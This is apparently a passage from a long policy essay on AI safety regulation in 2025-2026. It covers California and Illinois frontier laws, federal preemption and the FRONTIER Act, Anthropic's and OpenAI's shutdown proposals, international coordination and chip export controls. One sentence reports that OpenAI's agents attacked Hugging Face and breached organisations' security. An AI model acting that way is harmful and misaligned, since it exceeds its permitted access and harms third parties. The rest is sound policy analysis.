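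Lehane kept some of the old objections. He warned against "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws, and repeated that states should not manage national security risks or carry out highly technical reviews. But he no longer claimed that Chinese companies would ignore state laws and benefit from them, even though they were as free to ignore Illinois's law in July 2026 as they had been to ignore California's in August 2025.

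Eight weeks later, Lehane announced that OpenAI supported four more California bills, all of which had already passed the legislature. He wrote that "the recent jump in capabilities" had led the company to reconsider some of the bills, which it had not endorsed in the past, but he did not name them. He also wrote that harmonising state laws did not mean "freezing requirements in place", a different emphasis from his earlier warning about policy creep.

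| Bill | What it would do | Who would bear the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks | The assessors |
| AB 1405 | Require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence | The auditors |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for children's use of companion chatbots | Chatbot companies, including OpenAI |
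| AB 1864 | Require sellers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, to follow federal screening standards | The sellers and manufacturers |

Of the four bills OpenAI endorsed, only SB 1119 would put substantial duties on its own products, and OpenAI (2026) had already told Newsom in August that it strongly supported that bill. SB 813 is still significant because it would give a state a role in the technical assessments that Lehane had wanted to leave to federal experts. He said he would still prefer Congress to require them.

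Lehane also writes in his post that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but he gives no dates. His 2025 letter to Newsom, written while the legislature was considering SB 53, does not name or endorse the bill. The post is therefore more reliable evidence of OpenAI's view of the two laws in 2026 than of what the company did while legislators were still deciding on them.

### Two proposals for stopping a dangerous model

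On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend further safety measures for the most powerful AI systems. The order imposed no new duties on developers. The Russian technology site iXBT described Anthropic's and OpenAI's responses in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* ("Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed different ways of stopping dangerous AI").

Anthropic's proposal of 15 October would let the attorney general ask a court to temporarily suspend a model's release, internal use or further development if an independent review had confirmed that the model could cause catastrophic harm. Independent assessors would have access to developers' most powerful models, and a state-managed fund would pay them so that they did not depend on the companies they assessed. Developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months, covering internal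 models substantially more capable than their public ones.

In a letter of 20 October, OpenAI proposed that the law require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a threat arose. Depending on the case, a developer might have to stop a training run, isolate an agent or cut off its network access. Developers, cloud companies and businesses that deploy models would share the duty according to what each controls. OpenAI pointed out that a developer cannot always shut down copies of an open-weight model that other people are running. It also wanted annual audits of whether companies follow their own rules, with separate technical assessments when serious risks appear.

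The plans differ mainly in who decides that a model has to stop. Under Anthropic's plan, a court could overrule a developer that wanted to continue. Under OpenAI's, the developer has to recognise the threat and act, and a regulator may learn only afterwards that the developer failed to do so. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told iXBT that independent overseers should examine a developer's inaction as well as the measures it takes.

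This was a change for Anthropic, but one it had partly announced. In 2024 it had said that the attorney general's power to seek court orders could lead to overreach. Even then, its amendments would have let the state act before any harm occurred if a catastrophic risk was imminent, and it expected stricter rules to become reasonable within two or three years. OpenAI's position had changed more. In 2024 it wanted states not to regulate frontier safety, and now it was asking one of them to require emergency shutdowns, a kind of duty that the Chamber of Commerce had cited as a reason to veto SB 1047.

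Displacement should also matter most for restraints like a court order to stop developing a model. If the developer loses all of the activity (*x* = 1), the formula reduces to *dk*, so the order lowers total risk only if the work rivals take up is less dangerous than the work that stopped. That is likely at first, because the court would act only against a model that reviewers had found exceptionally dangerous. If rivals' models are a quarter as dangerous, total risk falls by three quarters even if rivals take up all of the work. But a rival may build an equally dangerous model a few months later, and the order would then have delayed the danger by only those months. iXBT reports no demand from either company that its rivals elsewhere accept the same rule first, although a short news report could have left one out.

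### What could explain the change

The table compares OpenAI's responses to the main state measures with two things that did change, the duties and the existence of matching laws.

| Measure | Main duties on large developers | Matching laws in other states | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Safety protocol, audits, shutdown capability; attorney general may act before harm | None | Opposed it |
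| SB 53, August 2025 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | None | Asked that other commitments count as compliance |
| SB 315, May 2026 | Similar to SB 53, plus annual audits | California and New York | Supported it |
| Newsom's order, October 2026 | None yet | Illinois, for audits | Proposed shutdown duties, audits and technical assessments |

The three laws hardly differ in their reach over outside developers. SB 1047 applied to any developer doing business in California, and SB 53 and SB 315 cover much the same companies. If anything, the later two are more partial, since their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and their fines are smaller. So partial coverage alone cannot explain why OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported the later two. It could still have been one of several considerations, but that would be a much weaker position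 than opposing any rule that leaves serious rivals free.

Lighter duties best explain why Anthropic moved from qualified approval of SB 1047 to full support for SB 53. The company had described in detail which duties it disliked, and legislators removed most of them. Lighter duties also reduce displacement, so someone who sincerely believed the displacement argument could reject the heavy law and accept the light one. Lighter duties explain OpenAI's positions less well. Kwon criticised no particular duty in SB 1047, Lehane asked for a way around state requirements while the much lighter SB 53 was pending, and the company then supported an Illinois law that was heavier than SB 53.

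The spread of matching laws explains that last step better. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the three laws are nearly identical. A company that already complies in California therefore spends little more to comply in Illinois, apart from the audit. Lehane gives the same explanation, and it is consistent with what OpenAI had said about patchworks since 2024. But it addresses only the complaint about inconsistent laws, not the complaint that Chinese rivals aren't bound by them. Also, when OpenAI argued in 2024 that California should not pass the first bill, there was no patchwork of frontier safety laws, and no existing law for other states to match.

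OpenAI said it made its September endorsements because of greater urgency, but urgency does not rebut the displacement argument. Suppose a duty raises total risk by 16% because it moves work to less careful rivals. If AI becomes ten times as dangerous in everyone's hands, the duty still raises total risk by 16%, but that 16% is now ten times as much harm. A developer that believed in displacement should then oppose the duty more strongly. Urgency favours a partial rule only if the rule reduces total risk, in which case the greater danger justifies more spending by the company to secure that reduction.

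The jump in capabilities could also have changed OpenAI's view of its rivals. It does not seem to have convinced OpenAI that they had fallen too far behind to take up its work, because Lehane wrote that models from around the world, including open ones, would increasingly approach the current frontier. OpenAI may also have learned how much such duties could prevent. Its own agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and Lehane now wanted a law requiring developers to notify any organisation whose security their models had breached. That is a good reason to change position, but it concerns how well the duties work, not which rivals they bind.

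Public pressure may have contributed too, though the evidence is circumstantial. In October 2025 a lawyer at a three-person nonprofit that had worked on SB 53 accused OpenAI of intimidation (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). The criticism of the Illinois liability bill came only weeks before SB 315. The attack on Hugging Face embarrassed the company and also gave it new information about the danger, so the timing of the September endorsements does not show whether they came from pressure or a real change of mind.

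Opposition had also become less likely to succeed. SB 1047 passed the California Senate by 32 votes to 1, so its opponents' best remaining hope was the governor, who vetoed it. He then convened the expert group whose recommendations SB 53 put into law, which made a second veto unlikely. SB 315 passed the Illinois House unanimously. A company that would have preferred no law had little to gain by opposing SB 53 or SB 315, and by supporting them it could hope to influence the next bill.

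## Federal preemption: one rule or no rule

Several large developers have asked Congress to replace state AI laws with a single federal one. This displacement of state law by federal law, called preemption, makes rules uniform, so a company faces the same rule in every state. The collective-action argument, however, supports a universal rule, one that binds every developer. If Congress banned state AI laws and put nothing in their place, the result would be uniform but wouldn't bind any developer.

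Preemption can set a floor, which is a federal minimum that states may exceed, or a ceiling, which forbids stricter state rules. The collective-action argument supports a floor. A developer that trained a powerful model in Texas and used it only internally might escape the New York and Illinois laws, but a federal law could bind it. Federal officials can also put more pressure on a foreign company than a state attorney general can, for instance by restricting its access to American chips.

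Removing state laws before a federal one exists is much harder to defend. It would give American developers more freedom without restricting Chinese developers any further. That would lower total risk only if the state laws had been raising it, and the transparency laws probably cost developers too little to have had that effect.

A federal ceiling, which would bar states from adding to the federal minimum, also needs a separate justification. Suppose California adds a duty. Like the existing state laws, it would in practice reach nearly all American developers and, on paper, any Chinese company that sells there. If the duty would push work to China, it would do so whether California or Congress imposed it. A developer worried about losing work to China therefore has a reason to oppose the duty itself, but not to oppose states' power to enact it. The exception is a duty that depends on where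 a company trains its models, because work could then move to Nevada. Even in that case, a federal rule as strict as California's would prevent the move just as effectively as a ceiling.

### Relief from state law in return for cooperation

In March 2025, OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for a national AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), who signed them, wrote that China could benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" because state laws were easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. He was objecting to rules that in practice would bind American companies but not their Chinese rivals, and he repeated the objection to Newsom five months later.

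His remedy would not have bound those rivals. Companies would work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", sharing what they knew about risks and capabilities. In return they would get intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts and protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example of such a rule was the vetoed SB 1047. He also counted 781 AI bills that state legislators introduced that year. The plan did include federal testing of foreign models and common technical standards, which could have helped the federal government learn how careful the rivals were. But it would have relieved American developers of state duties without imposing federal duties on anyone.

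Google's submission the same month also asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, and for a unified national framework focused on national security. Such a framework could impose strict duties or none, so a company that opposed all regulation could have made the same request.

That summer Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws. A clause in the House budget bill would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. Hung (2026) argues that the clause was not simply a demand for uniformity, because it would have blocked state laws whether or not they conflicted and created no federal oversight to replace them. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort in the Senate with a version that would have denied federal funding to states that enforced their AI laws. The Financial Times reported that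 lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass a moratorium. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium, as Butler (2025) recounts in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for the amendment once the moratorium was clearly going to lose. Supporters then tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

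A moratorium could also have made a federal safety law less likely. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) looked at how Congress treated earlier technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food, and found that it does not usually override state law without setting federal rules in its place. Congress is most likely to regulate when supporters of regulation can make a deal with an industry that fears a growing number of state requirements more than a single federal rule.

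Suppose state laws cost a company 10 a year and a federal law replacing them would cost it 6 (the numbers are invented). Even a company that cares nothing for safety will back the federal law, because it saves 4. If Congress suspends the state laws first, the same federal law would raise the company's costs by 6, and the company will lobby against it. A developer that sincerely wants a universal rule needs the support of companies less worried about safety, and a moratorium on state laws removes their reason to give it.

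Some supporters of preemption answer that delay also causes problems. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that preemption becomes harder as states pass more differing laws. That is a good reason for Congress to act soon, but it does not require suspending state laws before Congress has agreed on a replacement. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, proposed enacting a federal rule and preemption together. Frontier developers would have to disclose how they test for and reduce risks, and for three years states could not pass certain kinds of AI law.

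### Pressure on the states without a federal law

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened states that had "onerous" AI laws with the loss of some federal broadband money. The administration said the country needed one framework to keep pace with China (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that an executive order cannot block states. OpenAI had conceded in a footnote to its March submission that preemption would take an act of Congress.

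The administration could still discourage states from legislating. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican like the president, proposed a bill with much the same duties as SB 53, including public safety plans and a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). A wish for uniformity does not explain the objection well, because the bill would have given Utah roughly the same rule as California and so added little to any patchwork of state laws.

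Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits xAI and the Justice Department had brought against it. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override laws like Colorado's where they conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

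In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a statute to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", according to Lennett's *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026). States would remain free to protect children, enforce general laws and regulate their own use of AI. The administration opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI and preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards. Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). It would have addressed their complaint about inconsistent laws, but it contained no plan for binding the foreign competitors that the administration cited as the reason for urgency.

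### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have given frontier developers federal duties much like those in the state laws and added outside assessors. In return, states would have lost the power to enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. The preemption would have ended after three years, which Trahan's staff said would force Congress to revisit the subject (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026).

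Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed but concluded that it would do more harm than good. He thought courts would read "specifically regulating" broadly enough to strike down laws on other subjects, such as a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He would have accepted "one-to-one" preemption, in which federal rules on transparency, incidents and audits replace state rules on the same subjects. Axios reported in *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) that 203 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, had sent Congress a letter asking it to remove the preemption clause entirely.

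The sponsors moved towards Bullock's position in July, when they introduced the safety provisions separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, third-party audits and verification, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, so the word "new" was apparently not meant to protect them. In December, Fiefia was still criticising the three-year term from the June draft, telling the panel that Keith covered that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Section 9 of the July bill sets no end date, so its limits on states covered fewer subjects than the draft's but could have lasted indefinitely.

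The bill would be stricter than state law for some companies. A developer would count as large if, over three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. This would cover heavily funded start-ups whose revenue is too low for the states' main duties to apply. The bill would also set a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

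The July bill would shield more developers from state rules than it would regulate. Its duties would apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its preemption clause would protect every "artificial intelligence developer", which *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, defines as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. The bill would impose no duties on a Chinese developer whose model needed 5 × 10²⁵ operations, about 15 times as many as DeepSeek's V3, and a state that lowered its own threshold to cover that developer would probably be breaking federal law. A court might read the clause more narrowly, since its headings refer to "frontier AI". As written, though, the bill would make it harder to bind the efficient rivals that American developers complain about.

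On 19 November Trahan published an outline that made the bill a floor for state laws instead of a ceiling. It would override weaker state laws but keep those that protect the public more than the bill does. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The midterm elections had just given Democrats majorities in both chambers, which improved her chances of doing so.

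| Proposal | Federal safety duties on frontier developers | Effect on stricter state laws |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's submission, March 2025 | None; cooperation is voluntary | Participating companies escape state rules on frontier security |
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | States cannot enforce them for ten years |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | None | Lawsuits, and loss of some federal funds |
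| White House framework, March 2026 | Left to existing agencies and industry standards | Preempted if they impose "undue burdens" |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Transparency, incident reports, audits | Preempted for three years if they regulate model development |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar, plus federal power to suspend a model | Preempted in three subjects, with no end date |
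| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Similar, plus more on AI systems that help build new models | Preserved |

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. At the start of December, Trahan was still reworking the bill and had not released its full text. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

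Lawmakers from both parties, with support from their House leaders, were meanwhile trying to add limits on chip exports to the year-end defence bill. Those limits would do more to counter Chinese rivals than any of the preemption clauses, because they would reduce how much work Chinese developers could take over. Anthropic's chief executive backed three of the chip bills in his November essay, according to thezvi.

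### The case for a ceiling

Some serious reasons for wanting a federal ceiling on state rules are unrelated to competitors that the rules don't bind. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress had generally preempted state laws on new technologies to keep conflicting rules from splitting a national industry, to prevent one state from imposing its preferences on the rest, or to use federal expertise, especially on national security.

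Conflicting duties are so far a small problem for frontier safety. A company that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours also meets California's longer deadline. The conflicts Schruers described on the same panel involved online-safety laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that courts can resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law without a broad ban on state rules. That is true, but if New York and Illinois contradicted each other on something Congress had not addressed, preemption doctrine would not help, and a company might need Congress to choose between them.

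The cost to small firms is a better argument for preempting state rules on ordinary AI products than for preempting those on catastrophic risk. A small company that sells hiring software or a chatbot may well give up on a state whose rules it cannot afford to follow. It will not train a model with 10²⁶ operations, so the frontier laws do not apply to it. This would suggest a federal ceiling for everyday uses of AI and a federal floor for frontier safety, which is roughly what thezvi favours. The July bill did the reverse, capping state rules on catastrophic risk and leaving states free to regulate how businesses use AI. Fiefia opposes broad preemption but agrees with the bill's division between federal and state rules, because catastrophes cross state lines.

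The best reason to want a federal rule is expertise. Bullock points out that under Illinois's law developers choose and pay their own auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. He expects auditors to compete for business by demanding little. The Commerce Department could license auditors, revoke licences and set minimum standards. It could also require more of a company like xAI, which in Bullock's view complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones safety framework.

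All of that can happen under a floor, and Bullock himself doubts that the department's leaders would make the work a priority. If they neglected it, stricter state laws would still apply under a floor, whereas a ceiling would leave only the federal law. The July bill would have softened this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal law. Bullock also worries that broad preemption would keep a framework written in 2026 in place for years, when states have so far found it much easier than Congress to pass new AI laws.

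The worry about one state governing the rest deserves more weight when the duty is to stop developing a model. An audit required by Illinois has very little effect on people in Ohio. If a California court suspended a model's development, as Anthropic proposed in October, the whole country would lose that model, and Ohioans have no vote in California. National officials should probably make that decision. The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, but suspension is not among the three subjects on which it would preempt state law. The bill would, however, stop California from requiring developers to admit independent assessors, and the court order Anthropic proposed depends on those assessors' findings. The bill would therefore preempt the state duties that conflict least, without expressly preempting the one that most needs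 a single national decision-maker.

### Which developers want a floor

Anthropic has given the clearest answer. In a passage quoted by thezvi, Amodei wrote in November 2026 that any federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He added that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness. "Primarily" and "most areas" leave him room to accept some preemption. Still, Anthropic would have to obey any stricter state laws, so his position could burden the company.

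OpenAI has moved a long way from its 2025 submission, which sought relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. Under the "reverse federalism" it now supports, Congress would override state laws on frontier safety only after adopting a national standard. This fits the collective-action argument much better. The override would still stop states from setting stricter rules, and OpenAI's complaint about a patchwork of state laws supports that better than any complaint about Chinese rivals does.

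The evidence for other developers is older or less direct. In March 2025, Google asked for preemption with a national framework. xAI challenged Colorado's law in court, but that law concerned AI in decisions about people's lives rather than catastrophic risk. Schruers, whose trade association has ties to Google and Meta, told the December panel that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and that he wanted a harmonised national approach. Broadband Breakfast noted that his association was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the July bill.

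Trahan's November change from a ceiling to a floor gives all of them a clearer choice. If the duties and thresholds stay as they were in July, the floor will bind every company that the ceiling would have bound, and states could extend their own rules to more companies. A developer that would accept the July version but not the new one therefore can't say it objects because its rivals would be exempt.

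## What developers ask for when they ask for universal rules

A developer that believes premise 4, that a universal rule works because it binds every serious rival, should ask for such a rule. In 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all asked for rules that would apply more widely than a state law. Their proposals are detailed about American developers, less so about a group of democracies and vaguest about China.

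The employees' July 2026 statement, "Pacing the Frontier", came close to asking for something universal by calling for an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause. He thought they wanted the option of one, with third-party support when the time came. In assurance-game terms, they were asking for a way to raise *p*, the probability each firm assigns to its rivals' restraint. But the statement set out no duties and no response to a country that refused, so the companies' own plans are a better test.

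### National rules for frontier developers

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a federal law. Developers would have to evaluate their models for severe risks, publish safety frameworks, secure their weights, report serious incidents and hire an outside auditor every year. Before release, the most capable models would also need testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tested DeepSeek's safeguards. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

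Lehane called for mandatory national rules in September. He also wanted governments to set "safety bars" for slowing or stopping development, but he did not say who would decide that a developer had failed to meet one. He wanted the law to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems". He also warned against turning frontier safety into a policy on open weights, because most open models compete on cost and control, not at the frontier.

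That would spare small companies, but it would also exempt developers a few months behind the frontier, who matter most to the displacement argument.

Anthropic asked for wider coverage. Its June framework for federal law would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The compute threshold matches the EU's, so the framework could reach some efficient developers that the state laws and the FRONTIER Act miss.

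In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with the framework, Amodei modelled his proposed regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, within limits meant to prevent political favouritism.

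His five principles of November go further, because they cover development as well as release. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them. Developers would have to assess risks when they started training a frontier model and again when they began using it internally. They would have to give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Officials could stop training or internal use, and could extend the 60- to 90-day wait before a much more capable model helps to build its successor. They could also halt a model that reached a given level of capability without matching safeguards. Amodei asked for all this to be required by statute, whether or not China did the same.

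Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a lighter arrangement in July. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a standards body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that the scheme could become a mandatory condition of access to the market. It would then bind foreign sellers too. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the reviews uncovered major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). But while membership is voluntary, a developer that disliked the slowdown could leave.

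*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan within days. By September the administration had a voluntary framework that could give officials access to some models for up to 30 days before release. It did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Secrecy makes the framework less reassuring, because a developer cannot easily tell whether its rivals are going through the same review.

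On 30 November, the day Amodei published his principles, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, which could loosen as safety improved. Developers would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each actual next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8.

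Such a threshold could cover a developer that reached high capability with little compute, whereas a compute threshold would miss it. Anyone could measure the perplexity of an open-weight model after its release, as long as everyone used the same test text and counted words the same way. Measuring a private model would require the developer's cooperation.

In the statement, OpenAI also makes the collective-action argument. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes its call for shared standards so that progress can continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". Neither news report mentions an enforcer or a penalty for developers that ignore the standards.

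For Meta and xAI, the evidence is mostly endorsements of other people's plans. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Musk praised Hassabis's framework and later supported Amodei's September essay. Axios heard in July that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was writing a memo. Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' statement, but even a senior employee's signature does not commit the company. Praise for a rival's essay does not oblige xAI to accept any particular duty either.

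### A club of democracies

In his June essay, Amodei also proposed a coalition of democracies. Its members would coordinate their safety rules, share chips and the machines that make them, and deny both to adversaries. The coalition would start with like-minded countries and admit others willing to meet its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. Each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs, so national regulators would enforce the rules.

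Altman proposed a US-led forum in the Financial Times on 1 July. It would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). His models included aviation safety rules and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has policed civilian nuclear energy since 1957, including while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals. That precedent suggests a forum that rivals could join. But after a lunch with G7 leaders, Lehane spoke to reporters of a forum for "the different democratic countries", as Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* reported. Meeting the standards would be a way to keep access to frontier models.

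SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question. Outsiders see little of what happens in a data centre during training, whereas inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant. Analysts writing for the Brookings Institution urged the G7 to accept the industry's offer only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

Even an enforceable club would cover few developers that an American law would miss. Nearly all the companies at or near the frontier are American or Chinese, and EU law already covers Mistral, the best-known European one. A club would add leverage through the supply of chips. Companies in the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan provide much of the equipment and manufacturing that advanced chips depend on, so the US government needs their governments' cooperation to offer chips to some countries and withhold them from others.

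### Rules that would include China

Amodei addressed China directly in the three-step plan he published in September. First, frontier developers would accept embedded evaluators. Anthropic took this step on its own and wanted governments to require it of the others. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. He added that the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

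Companies cannot simply agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. In a podcast reported by Inc. Russia, Altman said the challenge was to slow down without appearing to collude or letting the largest developers use regulation to shut out competitors. He later said that companies should not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before improving safety. Companies most clearly needed governments for international coordination, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

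The table sorts the 2026 proposals by the developers or countries they would cover.

| Who would be covered | Proposal | Main duties | Enforcer | Treatment of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers under US law | OpenAI's blueprint, June | Risk evaluations, audits, incident reports, federal test before release | CAISI tests but cannot block a release | Tighter chip controls; federal agencies may not use unevaluated models |
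| Frontier developers under US law | Hassabis's standards body, July | Review up to 30 days before release; possible slowdown | Industry-funded body under federal oversight | Might later lose access to the market |
| Frontier developers under US law | Amodei's principles, November | Risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, waiting period, safety thresholds | Officials able to stop training, internal use or release | Tighter chip controls |
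| Frontier developers generally | Altman and Brockman, November | Limits on capability; safeguards before each threshold | None reported | None reported |
| Democracies first | Amodei's coalition, June | Coordinated safety rules | National governments | No chips or chipmaking machines |
| Participating countries | Altman's forum, July | Common standards | Left open | No access to the technology |
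| All countries with frontier developers | Amodei's third step, September | Coordination on safety, with verification | Left open | Chip controls stay in place |

### What support for a national law concedes

A US statute would still be a partial rule, because it would not bind Chinese developers with no American business. OpenAI and Anthropic nonetheless want Congress to act without waiting for the Chinese government. They have therefore conceded that a rule can be worth having even if it doesn't bind serious competitors, so neither can consistently reject another partial rule merely because it has the same gap.

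They can still argue about how large a rule's drawbacks are. According to thezvi's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers the worry about China by saying that America has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. He expects rivals to take up little of the lost work, so *d* in the displacement formula is small.

By his own estimate, the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up two or three months of it at most, unless officials extended the wait, and probably less, because researchers could keep working with older models. But the wait would apply at each large jump in capability, so three jumps could use up six to nine months of the lead if Chinese developers kept up their pace. If they depend heavily on copying American models, they would slow down too, and the lead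 would shrink less.

In September Amodei also wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment (making models do what their developers intend). That is longer than the lead he describes, so on his view of China, American developers could not safely take that much time alone unless their lead grew or Chinese developers slowed too. The audits and incident reports he proposes take little time and do not need China's agreement, but a long slowdown may well need it.

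### Chips and models as leverage

Export controls on chips serve two purposes, which the developers do not always distinguish in their plans. The controls can keep a country behind, which makes it less of a problem to leave that country outside a rule. They can also give the country a reason to join, if the controls would be lifted once it did.

Chinese executives have said the controls hurt their companies. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He has also said the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power to get the same results.

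Suppose, in invented units, that China would lose 3 in progress and gain 2 in reduced danger by joining a shared slowdown. It would refuse, because it would lose 1 overall. If joining also brought chips worth 2, China would gain 1 overall and might agree. If Washington meant to withhold the chips whatever China did, joining would again leave China 1 worse off.

Amodei's June coalition would offer chips to any country that meets its standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. The Chinese government seems very unlikely to accept that condition. Amodei's later plan, as he restated it in November, is for Washington to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". The controls would keep China behind, and China's main reason to cooperate would be its own fear of the technology. In its blueprint, OpenAI likewise treats leadership in computing power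 as "a frontier safety strategy" and asks for stronger export controls, without offering to relax them in return for restraint.

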